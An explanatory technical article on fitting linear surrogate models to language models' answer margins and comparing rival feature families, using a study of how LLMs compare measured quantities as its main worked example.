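# Linear surrogate models of a language model's choices, and the cue interactions they can miss

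## What is a linear surrogate of a language model's choices?

A linear surrogate is a weighted sum of hand-picked properties of an input, with the weights set so that the sum comes as close as possible to the output of a more complicated system. Engineers use such surrogates in place of simulations that take too long to run. Researchers also use them to approximate the choices of language models, the programs behind chatbots that continue a text by predicting what comes next. For a given question, the surrogate should favour the same answer as the model, and about as strongly, whether or not that answer is right. Researchers then treat the weights and the closeness of the match as evidence about what in the question affects the model's answer.

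### The choice as a number

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a single digit) that could follow the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. When a question has two possible answers, a researcher can append each one to the question and compute its probability. The log-probability margin is the logarithm of the first answer's probability minus the logarithm of the second's. The model's choice is the first answer if the margin is positive and the second if it is negative. The size of the margin shows how strongly the model favored that answer. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3, the margin is about +0.69 in natural logarithms. With probabilities of 0.46 and 0.44, the model would still choose "yes", but the margin would be only about +0.04.

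Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, used such a margin to study how language models decide which of two measured quantities is larger. The answers are several tokens long and differ in length, so the researchers averaged each answer's log-probability over its tokens. Otherwise, the longer answer would tend to lose because of its length.

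A weighted sum is better suited to predicting the margin than a probability, because the sum can take any value and a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes this point about log-odds, which are the same as the margin when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. It also notes the drawback that the weights then describe changes on the logarithmic scale, which is further from the model's final decision. For example, adding 0.7 to the margin raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, but raises one of 95 per cent only to about 97 per cent.

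### One comparison worked by hand

Take the question "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" It contains at least two cues, a cue being any property of the input that could sway the model's choice. One is the difference between the numerals, since 110 is far more than 1.2. The other is the difference between the units, since a metre is a hundred times a centimetre. Before a regression can use a cue, someone has to write it as a number, and a cue in that form is a feature. Sasaki and colleagues use differences of logarithms. In base 10, with positive values favouring the left-hand quantity, these are:

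numeral cue = log 110 − log 1.2 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 = +1.96

unit cue = log 0.01 − log 1 = −2

The sum is about −0.04. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers inside them, so this sum is the logarithm of the ratio 1.1 m / 1.2 m. The sign of such a sum gives the correct answer for any pair of lengths. Here the sum is only slightly negative because 1.2 m is only slightly longer than 1.1 m, and the two large cues, which have opposite signs, almost cancel.

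A surrogate with two weights looks like this:

predicted margin = a + w₁ × numeral cue + w₂ × unit cue

The constant a represents any fixed preference for the left-hand or right-hand answer, regardless of the quantities. Suppose it is zero. If the two weights are equal and positive, the prediction has the right sign for every pair. But suppose, with invented figures, that w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0.9. The predicted margin is then 1.96 − 1.80 = +0.16, and the surrogate wrongly picks 110 cm. The surrogate gets this comparison right only if the unit weight exceeds 98 per cent of the numeral weight.

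| Comparison | Numeral cue | Unit cue | Sum | Larger quantity | Prediction with weights 1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 cm or 1.2 m | +1.96 | −2 | −0.04 | 1.2 m | +0.16: 110 cm (wrong) |
| 110 cm or 5 m | +1.34 | −2 | −0.66 | 5 m | −0.46: 5 m |
| 110 cm or 0.9 m | +2.09 | −2 | +0.09 | 110 cm | +0.29: 110 cm |
| 5 m or 3 cm | +0.22 | +2 | +2.22 | 5 m | +2.02: 5 m |

With these weights, the surrogate wrongly ranks 110 cm above every length from just over 1.1 m to about 1.74 m, but ranks it correctly against all other lengths given in metres. Unequal weights therefore produce errors in a band next to the point where the cues cancel, all in the same direction. If the unit weight were too large, the band would be below 1.1 m.

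A cue's coding is the form in which it enters the regression. The table uses the continuous value. A signed coding keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "110 cm or 5 m" become identical inputs and the surrogate has to predict the same margin for both. A threshold coding uses a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the numeral cue exceeds 0, whether it exceeds 1 and whether it exceeds 2. A value of +1.96 is coded as yes, yes and no.

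A feature family is a set of features that together represent one hypothesis about what the model relies on. For example, one family contains the numeral difference and the unit difference, and represents the hypothesis that the output depends on comparing numerals and units separately. Another contains the two lengths in metres, and represents the hypothesis that the model first converts both quantities to a common scale.

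### Fitting the model's answers and not the right ones

The weights in a real surrogate come from a regression on the language model's margins, including those for questions it gets wrong. A regression trained on the correct answers would give numerals and units equal weight, because a length depends equally on both, and its weights would carry no information about any particular language model.

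*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) uses this difference to audit risk scores, the often secret formulas that rate how likely a person is to, say, default on a loan. The method fits one transparent model to the scores and a second, of the same form and on the same data, to the actual outcomes. One test case was a Chicago Police Department score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender. The released data had 16 features, of which the department said its score used eight. The model fitted to the scores gave importance only to those eight, and none to the others, which included race and sex. The model fitted to outcomes also gave importance to the unused eight, because they helped predict who would be involved in a shooting. Anyone who mistook the outcome model for a description of the police score would have concluded that the score used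 race.

Tan and colleagues also tested their procedure on a published stop-and-frisk score that adds up three yes-or-no circumstances with weights of 3, 1 and 1. Their fitted model recovered exactly these weights and gave everything else a weight of zero. This result is reassuring about the procedure, although a score that is itself a weighted sum is the easiest case for a surrogate.

How closely a surrogate reproduces the outputs is its fidelity. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate predicts:

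R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the outputs from their mean)

Suppose a model's margins on three questions are +2, −1 and −1, and the surrogate predicts +1.5, −0.5 and −1. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared deviations from the average margin add up to 6, so R² is about 0.92. A surrogate that predicted the average margin every time would score zero. Researchers compute R² on held-out examples, which are examples not used in the fitting, because a surrogate with many features can otherwise score well by matching chance patterns in the sample. A surrogate with a high held-out R² can still get individual choices wrong. If the true margin is +0.1 and the prediction is −0.1, the squared error is only 0.04, but the surrogate predicts the opposite choice.

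### What "linear" does and does not rule out

A linear surrogate is linear in its features, so it can still be nonlinear in a cue. For example, three threshold features for the numeral cue, at −1, 0 and +1 with weights of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.2, add up to a step function that rises sharply at 0, where the order of the numerals reverses, and only slightly at −1 and +1. With enough thresholds, a sum of such features can follow almost any curve in a single cue.

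Such a sum still adds the same amount for a given numeral cue whatever the units are. A function built from separate contributions, one per cue, is called additive. Suppose a language model chooses by the units when they differ and uses the numerals only when the units are the same. Reversing the order of the numerals might then shift its margin by 4 when both lengths are in centimetres, and by 0 when one is in metres. The main effect of a cue is the average change in output when that cue changes, over all settings of the other cues. If the two situations are equally common, the main effect here is 2. An additive surrogate would predict a shift of 2 in both situations and be wrong in both. It misses the interaction, which is the part of the output that depends on cues jointly and that no sum of separate contributions can express. Finer thresholds on the numeral cue would not help, because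 the margin follows one curve when the units are the same and another when they differ, and an additive surrogate can fit only one curve for that cue.

A researcher who suspects an interaction can add it by hand, for example as a feature that equals 1 only when the left numeral is larger and the units match. The surrogate is then still linear in its features but no longer additive in the cues. The transparent models of Tan and colleagues can include a term for each pair of features as well as a curve for each feature. Some features on the longer list of Sasaki and colleagues also combine cues, such as whether the left quantity (numeral and unit together) exceeds a threshold. A saturated model drops the sum and has a separate value for every combination of cue levels, so it can express every interaction among them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) uses a smoothed lookup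 table of roughly this kind alongside its additive surrogate. Without such additions, the surrogate misses interactions, which Sasaki and colleagues list among the limitations of their own linear analysis.

### Local surrogates and probes

The surrogates described so far are global, meaning that one set of weights covers the whole range of questions. A local surrogate describes the model's behaviour around a single input. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* for classifiers of text and images. LIME makes many altered copies of one input (for text, by deleting words) and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a short weighted sum to the classifier's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily.

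In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent held-out accuracy. LIME showed that its decision on one post depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature that matters around one input may not matter overall, and vice versa. They also note that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

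Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) applied the local approach to language models in *LAMP*. They ask a model to classify a text and list the factors behind its classification, with an importance weight for each. Then they change those weights slightly, ask again for the probability, and fit a linear surrogate to the results. Across three datasets and four older models (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large), the average R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, and LIME's scores were similar. Chen and colleagues conclude that many language models are locally linear in their decisions. That seems generous, since the surrogates leave more than half of the variance unexplained, though some of that variance may be noise because a language model can reply differently to the same prompt.

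A linear surrogate is easy to confuse with a linear probe because the algebra is nearly the same. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe as a model that predicts a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute. A surrogate instead predicts the network's output from properties of the input, and needs no access to the activations.

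Sasaki and colleagues fitted both kinds of regression. In a preliminary test, which amounts to probing, they predicted the exact log-scale difference between two lengths from a hidden layer of one model. A good prediction there shows that the activations contain the information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, says that early work largely assumed the network also uses what a probe finds. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), probes can succeed even on activations that have no causal connection to the output. A surrogate predicts the output itself, so it cannot score well on information unrelated to the answers. Like a probe, though, it gives only correlational evidence about how the model gets from input to output.

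### What people want surrogates for

One advantage of a linear surrogate is that a person can interpret its weights. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) fits a logistic regression, a weighted sum that predicts the log-odds of a choice, to language models' choices between pairs of items such as names or numbers. Each feature that an item has multiplies its odds of being chosen by a fixed factor. A weight of 0.4, for example, multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so an item with the feature is chosen over an otherwise equal item about 60 per cent of the time. According to the paper, the regression may shift weight from one feature to a highly correlated one that predicts better. A small weight is so only weak evidence that a feature does not matter.

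Surrogates also take little compute to run. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) simulates groups of 17 agents over 100 steps, so each run takes 1,700 calls to a language model. The study tests whether a fitted surrogate could replace those calls by predicting each agent's next action from a numerical description of what its peers are doing. One version correctly predicted that agents would stay put when their peers were symmetrically spread. It made the same prediction for situations that arose in the group runs, but there the language model acted. Replacing the calls this way depends on the new inputs resembling the ones used to fit the surrogate.

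In research on how models decide, linear surrogates are probably most useful for comparing hypotheses. Researchers can test which of two sets of features better predicts a model's margins on the same held-out questions. For example, if a language model converts 110 cm and 1.2 m to a common scale before comparing them, features built from the converted lengths should predict its margins at least as well as separate features for numerals and units. If the separate features predict the margins clearly better, that is evidence against the conversion hypothesis, at least in the form represented by the converted-length features.

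## How is a surrogate fitted, and how are feature families compared?

A regression can reveal the influence of a cue only if it includes that cue, so fitting a surrogate begins with a search for candidate cues. The researcher then generates inputs, chooses a target, codes the cues, runs the regression and tests it on held-out examples. Each of these steps can change which feature family performs best.

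### Finding candidate cues

Feature families most often come from an analysis of the task. In a question such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?", the correct answer depends on two numerals and two units. Sasaki and colleagues derived their feature families by grouping these four values in different ways. The resulting features included the numeral and unit differences, the two lengths on a common scale, and one length expressed in the other's unit, so that 110 cm becomes 1.1 and is compared with 1.2, as a person might do it. They also added surface cues, such as which units appear, for a total of 34 feature sets, including one that contains only a constant.

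Features can also come from earlier studies. Researchers already know that readers look longer at long and rare words. To predict how long people look at each word of a text, *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) therefore starts with the word's position, length and frequency. It then tests whether adding surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives the word, improves the prediction. This regression predicts human behaviour rather than a language model's choices, but the procedure is the same.

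For essays or job applications, nobody can write down the relevant properties so easily. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, have language models propose them. A model acting as judge reads two items, names the features on which they differ and states which item is stronger on each. Another call to a model groups differently worded features into a shared list. A statistical choice model then estimates a score for every item on every feature. For a given feature, it assumes that

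P(judge mentions the feature) = σ(f(Δ) + γ)

P(judge rates the first item higher, given a mention) = σ(Δ + β)

Here Δ is the first item's score minus the second's, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The function f(Δ) = log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the gap in either direction. The constant γ sets how readily the judge mentions the feature, and β captures any preference for the item that comes first. With γ = −1 and β = 0, a gap of 2 gives a 73 per cent chance of a mention and, if there is one, an 88 per cent chance that the judge favours the first item. With no gap, the chance of a mention falls to 42 per cent, so a judge's failure to mention a feature is evidence that the two items are similar on it.

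Arnaudo and colleagues tested the pairwise method on 200 synthetic cover letters in which they had planted 16 relevant features. Its scores tracked all 16. When they instead gave GPT-5.4 all the letters at once and asked for the distinguishing features, the result tracked 13. The pairwise method cost $3.45 and the direct request $0.26, but spending about $3.45 on the direct method by repeating the scoring did not raise its result above 13. Synthetic letters are a favourable case because the planted features vary almost independently.

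The researchers also applied the method to ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their minds. The 29 features it found there identified the successful reply in 62.6 per cent of test pairs, compared with 63.8 per cent for a hand-built set of 3,205 features and 59.3 per cent for reply length alone. With 800 test pairs, each figure is uncertain by about three points either way, so the features' advantage over length is not large.

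### Auditing a judge's own verdicts

In an appendix, Arnaudo and colleagues turn the method on the judge itself. They took 100 school essays from each of two collections and formed 2,000 pairs per collection. Four small models from different developers judged every pair. For each pair, a judge chose the better essay and then named the qualities on which the winner was ahead. The model of the verdict is a sum over K features:

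P(first essay wins) = σ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K + β)

A feature strongly affects a judge's verdicts if the judge's scores for it vary widely from essay to essay. On persuasive essays, the four judges gave thesis control almost the same importance (0.94 to 1.01), but their values for sentence-level control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. The total scores agreed well with human marks, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.92 across the two collections. On held-out comparisons, the predicted chance of winning differed from the observed frequency by one to three percentage points on average.

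This accuracy does not show that the breakdown into features is correct. The predicted verdict depends only on the sum of an essay's scores, so any split of the same sum would predict the same verdict. Apart from a very small penalty term, only the qualities that the judge mentions determine the split, so the audit is largely a record of the judge's stated reasons, scaled to fit its verdicts. It also cannot detect interactions. If a judge rewarded good organisation only in essays with a clear thesis, the total for those essays would include the bonus and the formula would still fit. The discovered qualities seem more useful as candidate features that a researcher can measure separately and test in an ordinary surrogate.

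### Inputs in which the cues vary independently

If two cues rise and fall together in the sample, a regression provides little evidence about which of them affects the model. The simplest remedy is a grid with the same number of questions for every combination of cue levels. Sasaki and colleagues built one to map accuracy, with 200 questions for each combination of 12 ranges of the numeral cue and 11 values of the unit cue. For the surrogates, however, they sampled evenly over ranges of the sum of the two cues. This controls how many close comparisons the sample contains but not the correlation between the cues.

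*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* has language models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each with four attributes at a low, medium or high level. It keeps only pairs where each option is better on at least one attribute. This removes trivial questions, but it also makes an option that is ahead on one attribute more likely to be behind on another. If all levels are equally common before this selection, the correlation between any two attribute differences is about −0.19, which is probably too small to matter.

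The study also presents each problem with two different attribute orders, and each order twice, once with the labels A and B swapped. Without the swap, a general preference for the option labelled A could look like a preference for that option's attributes.

### The target: margins or counts

A researcher with access to a model's probabilities can use the exact log-probability margin as the target, but must choose whether to sum or average the token log-probabilities. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sums them to compare a correct sentence with an incorrect one, while Sasaki and colleagues average them. The two methods can favour different answers. Suppose one answer has eight tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the other has six tokens with an average of −0.6. The averages favour the longer answer by 0.1, but the sums, −4.0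 and −3.6, favour the shorter answer by 0.4. Summing is safe when the two texts are about equally long.

Without access to probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question several times and count the answers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* collects three answers to each of 1,600 training prompts per theme and model setting. Such counts are noisy. A model that picks the first option 70 per cent of the time will pick the second in at least two of three answers 22 per cent of the time, so even a perfect surrogate would fail to predict some majorities. An exact margin has no sampling noise, so a poor fit suggests that the surrogate is missing something.

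### Coding the cues

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* codes low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1 and takes differences, which range from −2 to +2. This coding assumes that a gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one. A second version of its surrogate instead gives one-level and two-level gaps separate weights. Sasaki and colleagues place their thresholds for single numerals at powers of ten, from 0.001 to 1,000.

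For many regressions, researchers standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a penalty on large weights would treat a length in millimetres differently from the same length in metres. They must calculate the mean and standard deviation from the training examples only, or information about the test examples leaks into the fit. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which uses linear regressions to predict facts such as places and dates from numerical representations, follows this rule in all its cross-validated analyses. Cross-validation divides the data into parts, or folds, and tests on each fold in turn after fitting on the others.

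### Ridge and logistic regression

For margins, a common choice is ridge regression, which Sasaki and colleagues use. It picks the constant a and the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (mᵢ − a − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²

where mᵢ is the language model's margin on question i and xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for that question. The first part is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the weights, and α sets its strength. The penalty keeps a surrogate with many features from using large weights to match accidents of the sample.

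For counts, the usual choice is logistic regression:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = b₀ + Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model picks the first option on prompt i. If it did so yᵢ times out of nᵢ, the fit maximises

Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (nᵢ − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

which is the log-likelihood of the observed counts, up to a constant. When some combination of features separates the choices perfectly, the weights can grow without limit, and a penalty of the ridge type prevents that. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* fits its main surrogate without a penalty and adds one to the more flexible version only if the fit becomes unstable.

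When cues are correlated, the ridge penalty can spread the effect of one cue across the weights of several. Suppose two standardised cues, A and B, have a correlation of 0.9, and the language model's margin equals A. Regression without a penalty gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. With 200 examples and α = 20, ridge regression gives 0.725 to A and 0.225 to B, although B has no effect on the model. Two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large weight, and sharing the weight reduces accuracy only slightly because the cues are so similar. This sharing shrinks as the sample grows. With 20,000 training examples, the number Sasaki and colleagues use, even their strongest penalty (α = 100) would give weights of 0.97 and 0.02.

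The lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. It favours solutions in which many weights are zero, so it acts as a form of feature selection (*Probing for Reading Times*, 2026). When a group of cues is highly correlated, the lasso often keeps one and drops the rest, and which one it keeps can depend on chance.

The penalty strength must also be chosen without using the test examples. Sasaki and colleagues try five values, from 0.01 to 100, and keep the one that gives the best R² on 1,000 separate validation examples. They do this separately for each feature set, so none is fitted with a penalty chosen for another.

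### What to hold out

Sasaki and colleagues test their surrogates on 5,000 questions that they did not use for fitting. These questions test whether the weights work for new numerals, but the units and wording are the same as in training. A researcher could also hold out every question that compares centimetres with metres. A surrogate with a separate feature for each pair of units would then have no data for fitting that pair's weight, whereas one that uses the difference in unit size could still make a prediction. A stricter test for wording is to fit the weights on questions of the form "Which is larger, …?" and predict the margins for "Between … and …, which is larger?".

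Holding out whole items matters most when the data contain several versions of each item. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* uses 400 problems for training and 100 for testing, and keeps all four versions of a problem in the same set. If a problem's versions were split between the two sets, a surrogate with a value for every combination of cue levels could succeed by memorizing the answer.

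The essay audit by Arnaudo and colleagues holds out comparisons but not essays. Each essay takes part in 40 comparisons, so when the model predicts a held-out comparison, it has already estimated both essays' scores from other comparisons. Its good predictions show that the judge ranks these essays consistently. The test does not measure whether the features would predict verdicts on new essays.

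### Two measures of improvement

Once two or more families have held-out scores, the simplest comparison is a subtraction:

ΔR² = R²(family) − R²(baseline)

The baseline is a reference surrogate. Sasaki and colleagues use one with a single feature, the sum of the numeral and unit cues, whose sign gives the correct answer. They call this sum the Quantity Margin. They also compute a partial R²:

partial R² = (R²(baseline + family) − R²(baseline)) / (1 − R²(baseline))

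Partial R² is the share of the baseline's unexplained variance that the family can account for. Suppose R² is 0.60 for the baseline, 0.70 for the family alone and 0.80 for the two together. Then ΔR² is 0.10. The baseline leaves 0.40 of the variance unexplained, and adding the family reduces that to 0.20, so partial R² is 0.50.

ΔR² measures how well a feature family replaces the baseline, and partial R² measures how much the family adds to it. A family can have a negative ΔR² and still have a high partial R². In the quantity study, thresholds on the numeral difference have an R² 0.047 below the baseline's when used alone, yet their partial R² is 0.386. Numerals without units are a poor substitute for the full comparison, but they predict a good part of what it misses.

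Partial R² can also make a small gain look large. If the baseline's R² is already 0.98 and adding the family raises it to 0.99, partial R² is 0.50, the same as in the example above, although R² rises by only 0.01. It therefore makes sense to report both measures along with the raw scores.

Partial R² adds no new information when a feature family can already reproduce the baseline, the Quantity Margin. A surrogate with continuous numeral and unit differences can do this by giving them equal weights, and one with the two lengths on a common scale can do it by taking their difference. Adding the baseline to either family changes nothing, so partial R² is ΔR² divided by the share of variance the baseline leaves unexplained. If the features are signs or thresholds, the baseline does add information.

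The same approach works with log-likelihood instead of R². *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* computes how much more probable each held-out word's observed reading time becomes when surprisal is added to the baseline features.

*Clozing the Gap* (2026) uses this method to compare surprisal from the language model GPT-2 with cloze probability, the share of people who guess a word when asked to continue the text. The study fits one regression with each predictor alone and one with both, then checks whether the combined regression beats each of the others on held-out data. A paired permutation test estimates whether a gain could be due to chance. The test repeatedly swaps the two regressions' scores at random within each observation and records how often the resulting difference is as large as the real one.

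### Correlated and omitted cues

Correlated cues make these measures hard to interpret, even with plenty of data and no noise. Take cues A and B again, with a correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 1 each. Suppose one language model uses only cue A, and another adds A and B with equal weight.

| The model uses | R² of A alone | R² of B alone | R² of both | Gain from adding B to A | Gain from adding A to B |
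|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only A | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| A and B equally | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the model that uses only A, cue B still reaches an R² of 0.81, the square of its 0.9 correlation with A. A researcher who had tested only B would probably report that the model relies on it. For the model that uses both, the margin A + B has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8 and a covariance of 1.9 with each cue. Each cue alone therefore reaches an R² of 1.9² / 3.8 = 0.95, and the other can add only 0.05. Anyone who added B to A and looked at the gain would conclude that B hardly matters, though the model gives both the same weight. The partial R² of B given A is 0.05 / 0.05, or 100 per cent, because B explains all the variance that A leaves unexplained.

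The gain from a cue depends on which cues are already in the regression. A Shapley decomposition addresses this by averaging each cue's gain over all possible orders of entry. If the model uses two cues equally, and each adds 0.95 when entered first and 0.05 when entered second, each gets (0.95 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.50, which matches their equal use. Dominance analysis uses the same regressions but also checks whether one cue adds more than another regardless of which other cues are included. The number of regressions doubles with each added cue, so ten cues require 1,024, counting the one with no cues.

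For the model that uses only A, the average gives A (1.00 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.595 and B (0.81 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.405. B therefore gets about 40 per cent of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. Shapley values divide up the predictive power in a particular sample, and B does have predictive power there, so they cannot show whether the language model uses B. New questions in which A and B are uncorrelated could show this, because B alone would then score 0 for the model that ignores it and 0.50 for the model that uses both.

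Averaging doesn't help when a cue is missing from the list. If the true weights of A and B are w_A and w_B and the regression includes only B, B's fitted weight will be close to w_B + 0.9 × w_A, which includes most of the missing cue's weight.

The quantity study may contain a case of this. Sasaki and colleagues wrote every numeral with three decimal places, so 110 appeared as 110.000 and 1.2 as 1.200. The numeral with more digits was therefore always the larger number, and a model that favoured longer numerals would look much like one that compares their values. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens reduces the direct effect of length on the margin, but the model could still use length as a cue. Varying the number of decimal places would distinguish the two, because 1.20000 is longer than 110 but smaller.

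### Conditions for a fair contest

Two feature families should differ as little as possible apart from the hypotheses they represent, so that a difference in R² is evidence about those hypotheses. The easiest difference to overlook is probably coding, such as whether a feature is entered as a continuous value or only as its sign. Suppose a language model always converts the units correctly and always answers with the same confidence, so its margin is either +3 or −3. If the Quantity Margin is spread evenly around zero, it will reach an R² of only 0.75 as a continuous feature, because a straight line cannot fit a step, while its sign alone would reach 1. A researcher who tried only the continuous version might wrongly conclude that the model does something other than convert the units.

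Sasaki and colleagues use the numeral and unit differences in continuous, signed and threshold form, but the Quantity Margin only in continuous form. They also include thresholds on the two converted lengths, such as "the left length exceeds 1 m" and "the right length exceeds 1 m". These features describe each length separately, and no sum of them can fully express which length is longer. Part of any advantage for the signed and threshold differences could therefore come from how the features are coded. A fair comparison would include the sign of the Quantity Margin and thresholds on it.

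*Clozing the Gap* chooses a coding for cloze probability by trying several transformations and keeping the one that best fits reading times. Its comparison with surprisal therefore uses the strongest version of the older measure. Ideally, the codings of both measures are chosen this way, using only training data.

The families should also have comparable numbers of features. Fitting noise doesn't improve accuracy on held-out examples, but a larger family can capture more real patterns, including ones unrelated to its hypothesis. Arnaudo and colleagues therefore draw random subsets of equal size from each family and average their accuracy. At 16 features, their most reliable discovered features predicted persuasion 4.2 percentage points more accurately than subsets of a 42-feature list that GPT-5.4 had proposed after reading a sample of the debates.

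Every family also needs the same inputs and the same kind of regression. *World Properties without World Models* holds both constant when comparing representations, but notes that other explanations remain possible because the representations come from systems that differ in several ways, including architecture and amount of training text. Differences between feature families are easier to isolate because the researcher builds the families, but a family of unit-pair features, for instance, still differs from a family of unit differences in both its hypothesis and its size.

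Finally, comparing feature families requires questions on which they lead to different predictions. Most surrogates will correctly predict that a language model ranks 5 m above 3 cm, so a sample made up mostly of such questions gives every family a good score. Sasaki and colleagues therefore report separate results for close comparisons, in which the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller (a Quantity Margin between −0.2 and +0.2).

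In that subset, when two lengths are nearly equal but have different metric units, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numeral and unit cues almost cancel. A preference for large numerals would then produce the same choices as a preference for small units, and only the rest of the sample can distinguish the two preferences. Another option is to fit the rival surrogates on the full sample, then generate new questions on which they predict opposite choices, varying the cues as independently as possible.

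## What did surrogates show about how language models compare quantities?

Sasaki and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model converts two quantities to a common scale before comparing them, or weighs the numerals and the units separately. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Five are base models, which have learned only to continue text, and two were trained further to follow instructions.

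The questions come in five unit settings: metric lengths (millimetres to kilometres), imperial lengths (inches to miles), metric masses (milligrams to tonnes), and two settings that mix metric and imperial units, one for length and one for mass. The numerals range from 0.001 to just under 10,000.

### Accuracy near the boundary

The study orders its questions by the Quantity Margin, the sum of the numeral and unit cues. This sum is the logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities, so it is zero at the boundary, where the quantities are equal.

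Evidence about how language models represent numbers gives one reason to use logarithms. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that the internal representations crowd large numbers together, much as a logarithmic scale does. But *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites one study in which probes recovered numbers best on a linear scale, and another that concluded models encode each digit separately. In its own measurements, logarithmic size explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in how dissimilar the representations of different numbers were, and digit count explained 8 to 15 per cent. A logarithmic cue therefore seems reasonable, though digit count may have some influence of its own.

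To measure accuracy, Sasaki and colleagues sorted 5,000 questions into 18 ranges of the Quantity Margin, with narrower ranges near zero. In all five unit settings, the models were accurate when one quantity was many times the other and much less accurate when the two were close. Comparisons that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system, and metric lengths were generally easier to compare than imperial ones.

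Qwen3-4B-Base also tended to do better when the question asked for the larger quantity rather than the smaller, and when it spelled out "centimeter" instead of writing "cm". The drop near the boundary remained under every wording.

The researchers also mapped accuracy over a grid of numeral cues and unit cues. Errors clustered along the diagonal where the two cues cancel, which they interpret as the model having difficulty when cues conflict. But the Quantity Margin is the sum of the two cues, so wherever the cues cancel, the quantities are also nearly equal. A model that converted both lengths imprecisely would make its errors along the same diagonal. Pairs with the same unit could help separate the two explanations. For example, 110 cm and 112 cm are nearly equal, but the cues don't conflict because the unit cue is zero.

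### The scores of the rival families

The following results are for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Boundary examples are those with a Quantity Margin between −0.2 and +0.2.

| Feature family | R², all examples | R², boundary examples |
|---|---|---|
| All heuristic features (signs, thresholds, unit names and unit pairs) | 0.886 | 0.687 |
| Numeral and unit differences, thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |
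| Numeral and unit differences, signs only | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Each numeral and each unit size, thresholds | 0.714 | 0.077 |
| Two lengths on a common scale, thresholds | 0.713 | 0.027 |
| Numeral and unit differences, continuous | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Two lengths on a common scale, continuous | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Quantity Margin, continuous | 0.690 | 0.022 |

A surrogate that contains only the signs of the two cues is so crude that it makes the same prediction for "5 m or 3 cm" as for "9,000 km or 0.001 mm". Yet it predicts the model's margins much better than the Quantity Margin does, and its advantage is greatest at the boundary. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that a combination of rough cues about numerals and units explains the model's behaviour better than exact conversion alone. They compare this combination to the "bag of heuristics" that other researchers have proposed for arithmetic.

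At the boundary, the family with all heuristic features scores lower than the two signs alone, although it includes them. This is possible because each surrogate has one set of weights for the whole sample. Boundary examples make up about a ninth of the sample, if it uses the same 18 ranges as the accuracy test. The extra features can improve predictions for the other examples while worsening predictions at the boundary.

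### How much of the gain comes from coding

Unlike the Quantity Margin, the signed family gives numerals and units separate weights and keeps only the sign of each difference. Using separate weights with the continuous differences raises R² from 0.690 to 0.712 over all examples and from 0.022 to 0.063 at the boundary. Replacing those differences with their signs raises it further, to 0.817 over all examples and 0.763 at the boundary, so most of the improvement comes from using signs.

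The continuous families were always likely to do badly at the boundary. In metric length, the Quantity Margin can range from about −13 to +13. A straight line fitted to this range is almost flat between −0.2 and +0.2, so the surrogate predicts nearly the same margin for every boundary example. Its score there would be close to zero even if the model got every comparison right, as long as the margin didn't depend on the size of the difference.

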